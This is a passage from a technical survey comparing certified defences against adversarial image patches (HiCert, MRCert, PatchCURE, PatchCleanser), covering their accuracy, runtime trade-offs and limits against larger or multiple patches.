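Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, present HiCert, which certifies detection only. It assumes one square patch anywhere in the image. Like Minority Reports, it raises an alarm if a mask changes the answer. It also raises one if any masked image gives the same answer but with confidence below a threshold $\tau$.

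The second alarm lets HiCert certify images that the network misclassifies under some masks, as long as its confidence in each of those wrong answers is below $\tau$. Suppose a patch forces a wrong answer on such an image. The mask that hides the patch produces the same masked image as it would without the attack, so the patch can't affect the network's answer on it. If that answer differs from the forced one, the first alarm goes off. If it matches, it is one of the low-confidence wrong answers, and the second alarm goes off.

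On ImageNet with a 2% patch, this reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 points, compared with 9.1 points for ViP, an earlier detection defence. The gap does not measure false alarms on clean images, which become more frequent as $\tau$ rises until, at $\tau=1$, the defence warns about every image.

MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, certifies recovery against one square patch. Unlike PatchCleanser and PatchCURE, it can also certify an answer when the received image already contains the patch. The test used by those two defenses would require the model to give the same answer under every pair of masks as it gives on the unmasked image. If the patch has changed the answer on the unmasked image, the model gives a different answer when a mask hides the patch, so the test fails.

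MRCert uses up to four masks at once. For a clean image, it issues a certificate if the answer stays the same under every set of three masks. If the answer also stays the same under every set of four, the defence can certify all the attacked versions of the image as well. In tests by Zhou and colleagues with 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, the results were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified on clean images | Certified on every attacked version too |
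|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert's headline figure, 35.1%, is measured only on attacked images that the undefended network got wrong. It is the share of those images for which MRCert returned the correct class with a certificate. PatchCURE did so for none. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images for this test, using 16-pixel patches, which cover only 0.5% of the image. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's figure was 24.8%. PatchCURE gave more correct answers under that attack, 62.2% compared with 49.0%, but couldn't tell the user which of them were safe.

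### A choice for two users

If a system has to classify each camera image within 15 milliseconds on the graphics card that Xiang and colleagues used, masking the image is too slow. PatchCleanser takes 83 milliseconds per image in its faster setting and 461 in its most robust one. PatchCURE meets the limit, taking 10.3 milliseconds with 12 local layers and 14 by 2 groups, and 13.8 with 11 local layers. An undefended ViT-B takes 7.5 milliseconds.

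The version with 11 local layers is more accurate and meets the deadline on clean images, but it may miss it under attack. Double masking with six masks can then need up to 36 runs of the last layer, which is as much computation as three passes through the whole of ViT-B. The version with 12 local layers is the better choice for this user because the part it repeats is so small that an attack adds very little computation.

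The best choice of groups depends on how often attacks happen. Groups of 14 by 2 tokens are 2 points more accurate on clean images, while groups of 14 by 1 have 2.9 points higher certified accuracy. If an attacked image counts as correct only when it has a certificate, the wider groups are better unless attackers target more than about 40% of images. The wider groups also lose certified accuracy fastest as the patch grows, so they suit a user who is confident that patches will stay within the 2% limit.

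The second user wants to sort an archive of 50,000 photographs and has no deadline. At 2.1 images per second, PatchCleanser needs about six and a half hours, compared with less than five minutes for an undefended ViT-B. But it keeps clean accuracy at 82.5% and reaches 61.1% certified accuracy. Better training can raise certified accuracy without slowing the defence. Lyu and colleagues list 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy for MSGreedyCutout, which prepares a network for double masking by training it with the masks that are hardest for it.

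MRCert is the better choice if some photographs may already contain patches and the user needs to know which individual answers are safe, though it will certify far fewer answers. Detection may be enough if a person can look at every doubtful photograph.

### When neither approach fits

Every certificate in these comparisons assumes a limit on the patch's size, and masking tolerates an error in that limit no better than PatchGuard does. With the 36 masks designed for a 32-pixel patch, no mask fully covers a 33-pixel patch at about 4% of its possible positions. The uncovered strip may be only one pixel wide, but it enters a network that combines information from the whole image, so the proof no longer holds. An attacker who knows the mask layout will choose one of those positions.

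Overestimating the patch's size is safer but reduces certified accuracy. Allowing for unknown shapes also reduces it. *PatchCleanser* combines masks for six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be a square.

Defending against several patches is harder still. To hide two patches, the defence has to try every pair of masks in the first step, so 36 masks would require 630 runs even for a clean image. An image is then certified only if the model classifies it correctly under every set of four masks. On the same 500 images, *PatchCleanser* certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. PatchCURE with 12 local layers and 2 by 2 groups certified 34.9% against two 32-pixel patches and stayed fast, at 165 images per second. When Zhou and colleagues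 tried two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, PatchCURE certified no images.

Large patches defeat both approaches because they can cover the object itself, leaving neither any evidence to use. *PatchCleanser* certified 46.1% of images against a patch 64 pixels wide, but only 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image. When a patch hides the object, the builder needs another view of it, such as from a second camera.
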